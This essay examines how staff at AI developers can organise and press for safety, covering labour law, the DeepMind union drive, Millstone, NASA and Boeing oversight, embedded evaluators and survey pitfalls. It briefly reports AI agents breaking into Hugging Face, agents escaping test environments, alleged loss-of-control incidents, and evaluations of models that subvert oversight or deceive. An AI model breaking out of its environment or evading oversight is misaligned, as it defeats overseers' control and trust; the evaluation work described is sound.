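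Existing groups can also react quickly. Amodei refused the Pentagon's demands on a Thursday in February 2026. Early the next day, groups including the Alphabet Workers Union and Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published a joint letter urging their own companies to refuse too, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). The groups also demanded openness about contracts with US immigration agencies.

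### Alexander's case for organising

In November 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, urged safety-minded staff at AI companies to organise. He thinks top AI researchers can do without an official union because, unlike Starbucks baristas, they are hard to replace. He suggests that two employees would gain legal protection just by standing behind a sign that says "OpenAI Safety Union", or "OpenAI Research Council" if "union" sounds too hostile.

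A union that wins a secret ballot can force the company to bargain in good faith, though not to agree to anything. Alexander doesn't expect AI staff to take this path, which he says would restrict their campaigning on issues outside the workplace. An informal group could still press the company to hire independent evaluators by a fixed date, or to reveal how it divides its computing power. He thinks such a group would help well-meaning executives, because their promises are hard to believe when nobody inside the company can enforce them.

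His most ambitious idea is for staff groups at rival companies to agree on limits that their employers can't, such as the joint refusal to build hard-to-monitor models described earlier. He hopes such a deal could become an industry standard or a starting point for government action.

Alexander says the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports interested employees and is looking into other ways to organise. He vouches for the organisers as smart and trustworthy, but doesn't give their names, the number of members or the source of any funding. An employee thinking of joining should ask how many members work at her company, who can see the membership list and what the group would do if her employer demanded it.

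### Acting together under US law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces it. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers whose employer had fired them for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop, so Alexander is right that a small informal group can be protected. Even a single employee can be protected if she speaks for others or is trying to start a group action. The amount of evidence she needs to show this is less settled, because the Board narrowed its test in 2019 and broadened it in 2023.

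A research council that management sets up and pays for could be illegal, because the Act bars employers from dominating or financing organisations that deal with them over working conditions. Staff would have to run the council themselves.

Alexander overlooks the people the Act excludes. The Act doesn't cover supervisors, who use independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to effectively recommend such decisions. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who help make company policy. Coverage depends on duties rather than job title, so a "research lead" who only gives technical advice may be covered, while one who decides who works on what may not be. The researchers with the most leverage often run teams, so they may have the least protection, and the company could lawfully fire them first if they joined a protest.

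### When safety is a working condition

The Act protects demands that concern employees' interests as employees. Alexander accepts that "AI might kill everyone" probably doesn't qualify, because a disaster that harmed everybody equally wouldn't be specific to the workplace. He suggests starting with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that builds their successors. This would also automate researchers' own jobs, so colleagues who don't worry about catastrophe might join.

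Past rulings suggest that how staff present a demand can matter as much as its substance. In 2004 the NLRB declined to protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in their nursing home, because they were acting for the residents and not for fellow employees. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. An AI researcher who publicly calls her company's model dangerous could lose protection in the same way. Here is a rough guess at how common safety demands would fare:

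| Demand | Does it concern working conditions? |
|---|---|
| Notice and severance pay before AI takes over researchers' jobs | Yes |
| Protection for staff who report a skipped test | Yes |
| More people on an overworked testing team | Probably, if staff complain about the workload |
| Outside evaluators with employee-level access | Uncertain |
| No new training run until the model is safe for the public | Probably not |

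The Supreme Court said in 1978 that the law protects employees who campaign on issues beyond their own workplace, unless the link to their interests as employees is too weak. Exactly how this limit applies to AI safety will be unclear until the Board or a court decides a case about it.

### Strikes and replacements

An employer may hire permanent replacements during a protected strike over working conditions, but replaced strikers who offer to return are entitled to suitable vacancies as these arise, unless they have found an equivalent job elsewhere. Strikers therefore have slightly more protection than Alexander suggests in saying that a company can replace them and then fire them because their jobs are filled. If the employer's own breach of the Act caused the strike, it can't permanently replace them. But if their demand has nothing to do with working conditions, the employer can generally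 fire them, as Alexander acknowledges.

Researchers might prefer to refuse only the work they think dangerous and carry on with the rest. This is legally riskier than a full strike, even though it seems more moderate. The NLRB has long treated such partial strikes as unprotected, so a researcher who takes her full salary while declining to work on the next training run may have less protection than one who walks out altogether.

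Enforcement is also slow. The Board can order a company to reinstate a fired employee with back pay, but a contested case can take years, and by then the model she objected to may be obsolete. Alexander counts this delay as an advantage for groups that take legally doubtful action, since AI might transform the world before a court rules against them, but an illegally fired researcher would have to wait just as long.

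### Agreements between staff at rival companies

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, but Alexander is broadly right that negotiations between unions get less scrutiny than negotiations between companies. US law largely exempts unions that pursue their members' own interests, as long as they don't combine with businesses to do it. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a union loses this exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose terms on those employers' competitors.

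If staff groups at OpenAI and Anthropic each decided, without prompting from executives, to refuse work on models that are hard to monitor, they would have a reasonable argument that the exemption applies, especially if those models would make their own jobs harder. The argument would be much weaker if Altman had privately asked the OpenAI group to arrange the deal so that he could stop worrying about Anthropic. Alexander also concedes that a deal would be more suspect if it looked like a tacit agreement between the two chief executives.

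It's also unclear whether an informal group that bargains with nobody can rely on the exemption as confidently as a recognised union. Alexander expects any penalty to be weak, but private plaintiffs in antitrust cases can claim three times their losses, and a delayed model could cost its developer's customers or investors a great deal. The groups should get legal advice before they compare plans. Meanwhile, each could publish its own limits without promising the other anything, to give staff elsewhere some idea of what to expect.

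### The union effort at Google DeepMind

The most advanced attempt to unionise a frontier AI developer is at Google DeepMind's London office. In *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (The National, 2026), a software developer at the office said that management had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and had answered questions at company meetings with lines from the communications team.

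In May 2026 staff asked the company to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite as representatives of at least 1,000 people. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists their demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military
- the return of the promise not to make AI for weapons or surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
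- an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds

Existing members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98 per cent in favour of unionising. Headlines described this as a vote by DeepMind staff, but it is little evidence of what the rest of the office thinks. According to Mint, a company spokesperson told Fortune that there had been "no vote to unionise". Later that month DeepMind refused voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, the UK's conciliation service. tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu* reports that DeepMind told staff these talks could lead to a formal ballot within months.

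At the start of December, staff had not yet voted but expected to soon. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) says the union would represent 1,200 people and needs more yes votes than no votes. Organisers hope more than half the office will take part. If half voted and 60 per cent of them said yes, the union would win with the support of 360 people, or 30 per cent of the office. Turnout matters beyond the legal result because management could reasonably doubt whether so few people could sustain a strike.

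Management argues that the union could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which projects people work on. UK law does require employers to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to more. Staff therefore need leverage to win their demands about military work. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries about losing researchers and hasn't laid anyone off in years.

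The organisers have also discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop making significant improvements to Gemini but continue with minor updates to avoid detection. This might protect participants, but it would do little to persuade colleagues to join, because they couldn't see how many others were taking part. Managers who didn't know about the strike would also have no reason to offer concessions.

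Other unions are recruiting too. In November Prospect reached an agreement that lets it speak to Google's staff across the UK, according to Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. At Meta, more than 1,600 workers signed a petition against the tracking of their computer use, and a London employee began recruiting for a CWU branch, Bansal reports. The tracking affects everyone's working day, so opposition to it may attract people who would never join a group about AI risk.

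### Four objections to organising

Organising doesn't remove the personal risk of acting. A group of 300 people who each paid $5,000 a year would collect $1.5 million, enough to give 30 dismissed members $50,000 each for rent and lawyers. The fund couldn't replace millions of dollars in unvested shares. Joining a strike doesn't in itself end an H-1B researcher's right to stay in the United States, but losing her job starts the 60-day grace period. Good pay is one reason so few US technology workers have organised. In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, Andrias writes that only 1.3 per cent of people in professional and technical services belong to a union, and that many also identify with their company's mission. She thinks this idealism can also lead people to organise, because those who joined to do good feel betrayed when their employer breaks its principles.

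Automation may also shrink the staff's leverage. Alexander thinks AI could start making researchers obsolete as soon as 2027. Lovely expected full automation of AI research to take longer than the shortest forecasts of early 2026, but agrees that researchers' power will disappear once computers can do their jobs. He also doubts that researchers can use that power to stop their employers from pursuing full automation. Staff got Google to give up Project Maven, but it was one contract among many, and Palantir took it over. A demand to stop building more capable models would threaten an AI developer's main business, so executives would resist it much harder.

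Open confrontation can make management less willing to listen. Google fired 28 employees in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel, according to The National. A company that fears strikes might also share its plans with fewer people, which would make safety problems harder to spot. But pressure sometimes softens management. The DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn that their management was "timid" after a wave of bad publicity. A group that begins by asking for a published answer to a safety question gives managers less reason to treat it as an enemy, and can still escalate later.

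Members may also want different things. The DeepMind campaign grew mainly out of opposition to military contracts, but one of its organisers thinks staff in the United States worry more about AI's threat to humanity. Some employees would refuse all military work but see little danger in the next model, while others would accept military work but worry about the next model. They could still agree on whistleblower protection, independent oversight and a right to refuse work. If the group claimed that all its members wanted a halt to training, those who didn't could truthfully tell management that it didn't speak for them.

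### Whether to leave or stay

Some campaigners think worried employees should resign instead of organising, an approach they call SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Scott Alexander argued against making it the main strategy. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He added that the two sides differ less in practice than it seems, since Alexander also supports a global pause.

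The best case for leaving is that it stops a person's contribution at once, and colleagues can see that she has gone and roughly what she gave up. It is harder for them to tell whether somebody who stays is changing the company or has found a comfortable reason to keep her salary. She may not know herself, particularly after several years among people who share her employer's assumptions.

Staying at an AI developer makes most sense for someone whose replacement would do the same work with less concern for safety. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *do you work at an ai lab please quit* put the chance that AI kills everyone above 50 per cent, but still thought worried staff should stay so that many of them could press for a pause together. When worried staff resign, a staff group also loses the people most likely to act first.

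This case is weaker if the company uses the extra time badly. Alexander wants to leave room for a fallback plan in which the more careful companies get ahead, make their most powerful models safer while they still have a lead, and release them as late as they can. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is much the same as the openly nationalistic plan to win the race, because in both the supposed good guys build dangerous AI as fast as possible. An employee who stays because of the fallback plan has to believe that her company will slow down when it is ahead, while one who stays only to organise has to believe that her colleagues will join her.

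Sofia Liguori used machine learning at DeepMind to help electricity grids route power. She considered not returning from maternity leave, but she stayed another year and organised against military work, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She helped to arrange a demonstration, and after Google announced a classified Pentagon contract, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working. By the time she resigned in October 2026, she had concluded that petitions weren't enough and that staff should have gone on strike.

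Liguori's departure contributed to a quick change in how Google used a contract clause that barred staff from criticising the company for life. Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, had formally complained about the clause in September and said nothing came of it. On 21 October, Liguori described the restriction to the BBC, and Kirsch, who had also resigned, posted the clause online. Dozens of current staff then discussed it on an internal platform. By 3 November, Google had told staff that it wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left and had dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires, as International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports. Google left existing staff contracts unchanged and continued its military work, which would have cost it far more to give up.

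Public resignations and objections from inside may therefore work best together. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that both work partly because companies fear losing the talent they need. A resignation strengthens that fear, which gives the colleagues who remain more leverage, as long as enough of them are organised to use it.

An employee could stay but refuse work she thinks is harmful, leaving the company to decide whether to fire her. A dismissal might attract more attention than a resignation, but the company could move her to a harmless project and wait for people to lose interest. Before choosing to stay, she could write down what she and her colleagues need to achieve within six months and give a copy to a friend outside the company. If they fall short, she will find it harder to persuade herself that they only need a little longer.

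## Turning staff pressure into changed safety practice, and checking that it lasted

Suppose a confidential survey finds that 45 per cent of the people who test a developer's models would be afraid to ask to delay a launch. The chief executive thanks them and promises to do better. A year later nobody can tell whether he has kept his promise, because he never said what he would do.

To turn a finding into a changed practice, management has to put one named person in charge, choose a specific decision to make differently, set a deadline, publish its response and let an outsider check the result. The table shows a weak and a strong version of each step, using the example of a finding that staff fear delaying a launch.

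| Step | Weak response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | "Leadership" will reflect on the result | The head of model testing is responsible, and her name is on the plan |
| Specific decision | Managers will encourage people to speak up | Any tester can postpone a launch by ten working days by giving a written reason, and only the chief executive can overrule her, also in writing |
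| Deadline | "Over the coming year" | The rule applies from 1 March, before the next launch |
| Published response | A few slides at a company meeting | Everyone can read the plan and, each quarter, the number of postponements that testers requested and the chief executive overruled |
| Outside check | Management repeats its own survey | An evaluator reads every request and checks six months later what happened to the pay and jobs of those who made one |

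The strong response is believable because management gives up something it values. An executive who had no intention of changing wouldn't let a tester hold up a launch for two weeks. The rule also helps employees who doubt that their colleagues would join them, because one employee's request is enough to delay a launch.

Testers might still never ask to delay a launch. Six months without a request could mean that no launch needed delaying, or that testers are as frightened as before. A drill could help to tell which. With the chief executive's agreement, the evaluator could plant a serious fault in one set of test results and see whether anyone asks for a postponement. Staff should know that drills will happen, but not when.

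### Millstone

The Millstone nuclear power station in Waterford, Connecticut, eventually took all five steps, but only because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, forced its owner to. According to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), the owner, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, had been reviewing its treatment of staff since 1991 and kept reaching similar conclusions: managers failed to fix problems, nobody held them to account, and they tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns. In January 1996 another internal review found many of the same faults, because the company had never properly carried out the earlier recommendations.

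An NRC team then reviewed a decade of complaints. Employees had been taking an average of 42 allegations a year to the regulator, which suggested that the company's own channel didn't work. Employees also believed that managers who retaliated went largely unpunished. Many defects were now coming to light at all three reactors, and the NRC inferred that some staff had been reluctant to report them. A State of Connecticut advisory council criticised both the company and the NRC for responding poorly to employees' concerns.

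All three reactors had already stopped for other reasons. As Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, recounted, one closed for refuelling in November 1995, and the company shut the other two early in 1996 after finding problems with safety equipment. In June 1996 the NRC ruled that none of them could restart without its permission. That October it set these terms:

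- The company had 60 days to produce a plan for handling staff concerns and preventing retaliation, and to start carrying it out.
- It had 30 days to propose an outside overseer, whose members could have had no direct part in the work they would oversee.
- The overseer could go anywhere on the site, investigate alleged retaliation and survey the staff.
- The overseer had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least every quarter, and the company had to answer each recommendation.
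- If an employee wouldn't take a safety concern to either the company or the NRC, the overseer had to accept it and pass it to the NRC.
- The oversight would continue until the company's performance satisfied the NRC that it had corrected the problem.

In April 1997 the NRC approved Little Harbor Consultants as overseer. The firm drew up 12 attributes of a strong safety culture, interviewed employees that summer and again in February 1998, and used the results to judge the company against four criteria for restarting. Meanwhile, the company trained its managers, set up an employee panel to monitor the concerns programme and improved how it investigated reports. Little Harbor, the company and the NRC discussed progress at about a dozen meetings near the site, which the NRC opened to the public. In April 1998 Little Harbor judged the company ready, and in June the NRC authorised the first restart,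 nearly 20 months after its order.

The regulator kept checking after the restart, when the company had less reason to behave well. NRC staff visited about every three weeks and carried out two week-long evaluations. After the first, they had eight matters to follow up, including a coming reorganisation and who would monitor the culture once the overseer had left. Travers (1999) then recommended ending the oversight in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*. The backlog of concerns, the number of retaliation cases, the allegations reaching the NRC and the speed of investigations showed no sign of getting worse. In surveys and interviews, the overwhelming majority of employees said they were willing to raise concerns, and most of those who had used the programme said they would use it again. NRC Commissioner Diaz (1999) agreed in *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*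 that the improvement had lasted.

Travers also warned that the new arrangements were still somewhat fragile. Having an overseer on site hadn't prevented a case of possible retaliation in the summer of 1997, which the NRC was still pursuing 18 months later.

Little Harbor's contract barred it from working for the wider group for 12 months after the order ended, so it had little reason to flatter the company. But the company then asked to lift the ban so that it could keep hiring the firm, and NRC staff didn't object because they thought Little Harbor had been suitably critical. That may have been sensible in this case, but an overseer who expects the same exception has a reason to flatter the company, which the ban was meant to prevent.

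Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the order, because the company was also replacing managers and repairing the reactors, and there was no similar plant without oversight for comparison. The programme did survive. In The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021), the next owner's chief nuclear officer said that Millstone still had such a programme, like every other nuclear plant. His statement is weaker evidence that staff trusted it. The company's strongest reason to cooperate was surely that it couldn't sell electricity from Millstone until the NRC was satisfied. No US regulator licenses AI models in this way, so staff at a developer would need some other source of pressure.

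### NASA and Boeing

NASA's attempt to change its culture had a weaker check. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, because foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Engineers had wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email insisting on the pictures but never sent it. Investigators concluded that NASA's culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had.

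NASA hired a consultancy, Behavioral Science Technology, which surveyed the agency's staff in early 2004. Employees valued safety highly, but many weren't comfortable raising concerns with managers. When the consultancy repeated the survey later that year at centres where it had started work, scores had risen. In July 2005 the next shuttle to fly, Discovery, also lost a large piece of foam during launch, and NASA grounded the fleet again.

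The lost foam doesn't prove that the survey was wrong, since engineers can speak freely and still misjudge a technical problem. But a better score after a few months didn't guarantee that the shuttle was safer. The consultancy was also measuring the success of its own programme, whereas Little Harbor was judging someone else's work.

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress required a panel of outside experts to examine the company's safety culture. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and published its report in February 2024. It found a gap between what senior management said about safety and what other employees experienced. Many staff didn't trust the company's reporting system. They doubted that reports were confidential and that anyone would act on them. Managers who decided an employee's pay and promotion could also investigate her concern.

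The regulator gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan. Boeing later said that reports to its Speak Up system had risen by about 500 per cent in early 2024. Employees might have begun to trust the system, but a panel had also blown out of a 737 MAX in flight that January, which would have made people look harder for faults whether or not they trusted it.

### Does feedback to managers make work safer?

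Survey results can change how managers behave if they are specific enough. *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) reports a randomised trial at a manufacturing company. Researchers asked seven to nine workers under each supervisor what he had said in their most recent conversation. Some supervisors, chosen at random, then had two private feedback sessions on how far they had combined safety with productivity in what they said. The others got no feedback. Eight weeks after the 12-week programme, workers under the first group reported a better safety climate, and their safety audits, which didn't rely on workers' answers, had also improved. The second group's climate and audit scores hadn't changed. The feedback covered what each supervisor had recently said, which he could change the next day, whereas a company-wide score would have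 given him much less guidance on what to change.

Asking staff about problems and then failing to fix them can do harm. *The Effectiveness of Management-by-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2015) describes an 18-month programme in which senior hospital managers visited wards and asked staff what needed improving. The researchers chose at random which hospitals would take part, and on average the programme made performance worse. Hospital areas did better if they started with easy problems, or if a senior manager was responsible for getting problems solved. The researchers didn't assign those approaches at random, so better-run areas may have been more likely to choose them. The result still supports making a named person responsible for each problem, and a developer could begin with something it can fix within a month.

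Better safety climate also goes with fewer accidents, but the link is modest. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of about −0.24 between an organisation's climate and its later injuries. If half of all teams had a good climate and half had an above-average number of injuries, a correlation of that size would put about 38 per cent of the good-climate teams in the high-injury half, against 62 per cent of the others. Injuries predicted later climate slightly better, with a correlation of about −0.29, so a poor climate score may partly reflect an accident that everyone already knows about.

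The employees' view of managers' commitment to safety was the best predictor of injuries, which is a reason to ask about it directly. AI developers hope never to have a catastrophe, so they can't check whether the same correlation holds for catastrophes. They could instead compare teams' survey scores with smaller failures, such as agents escaping a test environment or staff skipping a required check.

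### Robinson's case for borrowing from older industries

David Robinson thinks AI developers should hire people from aviation and nuclear power. Before he quit OpenAI, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its launches and led the drafting of its current policy on catastrophic risks. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* gives the title of his essay in The Atlantic as "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* dates it to 3 October 2026.

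He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and then improving the safeguards, which the company calls iterative deployment. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reported his argument that this "guarantees periodic failures", which become more dangerous as models become more capable. He wanted several layers of safeguards, as at a nuclear plant or a busy airport, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had never knowingly met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also thought existing expertise wouldn't be enough. He wrote that before developers build much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

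thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collected several replies. Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism correct and said that practices suited to the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. That carries some weight, because he had less reason than Robinson to find fault with his employer. The OpenAI employee known as roon defended iterative deployment. If building larger models has become too dangerous, he argued, the company will have learnt this by releasing the earlier ones.

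Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted having helped to spread the idea. He still thought companies should learn from experience what they can't learn otherwise. He objected to releasing products with flaws the company already knows about, which speeds up launches but teaches little. His objection answers part of roon's defence. It also suggests measuring how many of the serious faults that appear after a launch had already been recorded by a tester.

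Mowshowitz accepted Robinson's proposals but thought they would have suited the models of six months earlier better than those coming in six months. He thought conventional safety engineering wouldn't be enough for systems much more intelligent than people. Robinson's call for new science partly meets this objection, although Robinson is less worried about extinction than Mowshowitz.

Millstone and Boeing employed many people with the experience that Robinson found missing at OpenAI, yet their staff were still afraid to speak up. A former reactor inspector could write a better launch procedure for an AI developer, but she would also need the power to stop a launch. Older industries also learnt much of what they know from accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that learning this way may not work for AI, because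 some of its possible harms would be irreversible.

### Promises that companies took back

Staff protests over Project Maven won two commitments from Google in 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against the Pentagon contract, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, which anyone could confirm when it ended the following year. Within a week of that announcement, Google also published a weapons pledge, which took years to test and which the company dropped in 2025.

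Google had made the pledge alone, so the company could drop it without outside approval. It also hadn't promised to warn its staff first.

Anthropic withdrew a promise more central to its reputation, a commitment in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the version of the policy published that February dropped this commitment, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The familiar argument for the change is that pausing would let less careful rivals get ahead. But Anthropic decides whether its lead is significant, so staff would find the new condition hard to enforce.

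In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, published its latest AI Safety Index. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

A company may have good reasons to change a safety policy, for example if it finds that a test measures nothing useful. Stelling and colleagues observe that outsiders can't easily tell such changes from a weakening of standards unless the company lists and justifies each one. A developer could promise 90 days' notice before removing any safety commitment, along with its reasons and a comment from an outside evaluator. This would give staff three months to object. The developer could break that promise too, but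 doing so quietly would be harder.

Staff should also compare any concession with what they first asked for. Wiblin describes a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated privately in 2026, which he thought would make it very hard for governments to stop a company from training a dangerous model. After fierce criticism, the company agreed to rewrite part of it. As Wiblin understood the offer, states could set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches but still could not halt training, which was his main complaint.

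### What happened to the promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have since given evaluators access, but on quite different terms.

Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for this work and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's.

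In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. METR's terms come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and Apollo's come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

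| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to subvert oversight, for agreed models and periods |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | OpenAI chooses the staff, and Apollo may suggest names |
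| Publishing | Anthropic can't block a report | Apollo can publish its own conclusions |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential material, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because it is unfavourable |

Both evaluators may explain publicly how redactions limited their reports. Anthropic's terms also give METR more freedom to disclose information than its earlier arrangements did. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. But only METR has this top level of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that does narrower reviews at Anthropic, needs the company's permission to publish.

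In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the scheme as part of its commitments under the late-September White House accord and, he noted, didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He also thought Goodfire's role, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers understand their models, looked much like contract work. OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase, so it could still widen them.

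The rules on talking to staff may matter more to frightened employees than access to the models. Suppose a tester at OpenAI tells Apollo that the company skipped a check. According to Apollo's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. But the tester may never meet Apollo, because OpenAI decides whom Apollo can talk to.

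Some staff may avoid evaluators anyway. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, said former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones for messages to outside groups. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed his account. At Millstone, the overseer's tasks included surveying staff about how the company treated their concerns, but none of OpenAI's four assessors has that job. Transluce, for example, explained in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of its models for deception and similar behaviour.

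A court might learn more about the culture than the assessors do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that about 80 incidents showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The claims are unproven, but if the case continues, lawyers could question employees whom OpenAI would not have chosen.

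### When the score rises and nothing has changed

Suppose 600 of a developer's 1,000 employees say that they feel safe raising concerns, and 150 of the other 400 then leave. In the next survey, 600 of the remaining 850 say they feel safe, so the score rises from 60 to 71 per cent although nobody has changed their mind. If the company then hires 150 people, 120 of whom say they feel safe raising concerns because they have never needed to raise one, the score reaches 72 per cent.

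The remedy is to compare the same people at both dates. The custodian can use private codes to link each person's two answers without knowing their name, and leave out anyone who took only one survey. In this example, 600 of the 850 people who stayed felt safe at the start, so their score was 71 per cent both times. The company should publish this comparison next to the overall figure, along with the number of people who left. If codes would make staff nervous, the company could instead report separately on people who have worked there for at least two years, though this is rougher and doesn't correct for those who left.

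Counts of reports are also misleading. Suppose a company has 100 safety problems in a year and staff report 20 of them. After a successful reform it has 60 problems, but staff trust the reporting system more and report half of them. Reports rise from 20 to 30, even though problems have fallen by 40 per cent. A manager with a target of fewer reports would then have an incentive to undo the reform.

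The same problem makes the fall in allegations at Millstone ambiguous, because employees who had given up would also have sent fewer. The NRC had better grounds for optimism in surveys from the same period, which found that most staff were willing to raise concerns. An AI developer could check the ratio of reports to problems directly by having an evaluator search a random sample of projects for problems and count how many of them staff had already reported.

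### What grading documents misses

Outside ratings avoid some of these problems because management doesn't set the questions. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on proposals by Campos and colleagues. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, and OpenAI scored 33. Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16, and the median was 18. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could improve a great deal without devising new practices.

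The ratings can help staff choose what to ask for. For example, seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and most didn't mention a dedicated risk executive. An employee who wants a named person to be responsible for launch decisions can point to Anthropic, which scored 75 per cent on that criterion.

A high score shows what a company has written down, which may differ from what it does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the model card its framework had led people to expect. A company could also earn marks for having a danger threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch anything. Conversely, a careful company scores badly if its document is thin.

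Companies can also change their policies after they've been rated. Anthropic's policy earned the top score when it still included the commitment to pause, which the company dropped a few months later. OpenAI's framework came second with 33 per cent, and the following July its agents broke into Hugging Face. One breach doesn't make the ratings worthless, but it shows that the score didn't measure how well OpenAI controlled its agents.

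Raters who look at different things also reach different conclusions. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than frameworks. Its seven reviewers graded companies on 37 indicators, using policies, research, news reports and a survey of the companies. They gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. But four of the nine companies didn't answer the survey, and the French developer Mistral, which failed, objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. The raters also have interests of their own. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and SaferAI, which produced the 12-company study, disclosed that it had helped to write the framework that came third.

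### A set of checks

A developer can distort any one of these measures, but it would have more trouble distorting several at once. Staff could ask for four, each with a comparison that makes it harder to manipulate.

| Check | How it can mislead | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Launches that staff asked to delay, and how many management delayed | Managers can add spare weeks to the schedule and call them a delay | Launch dates in plans from several months earlier |
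| Concerns closed within 60 days | A manager can close a case without fixing anything | Whether the person who raised it agrees that it is fixed |
| Employees who leave within a year of raising a concern | They may go because they are worried, not because of how managers treated them | Departures among similar colleagues, and exit interviews by the custodian |
| Outside ratings | Raters may see only documents | Evaluators' findings about what the company did |

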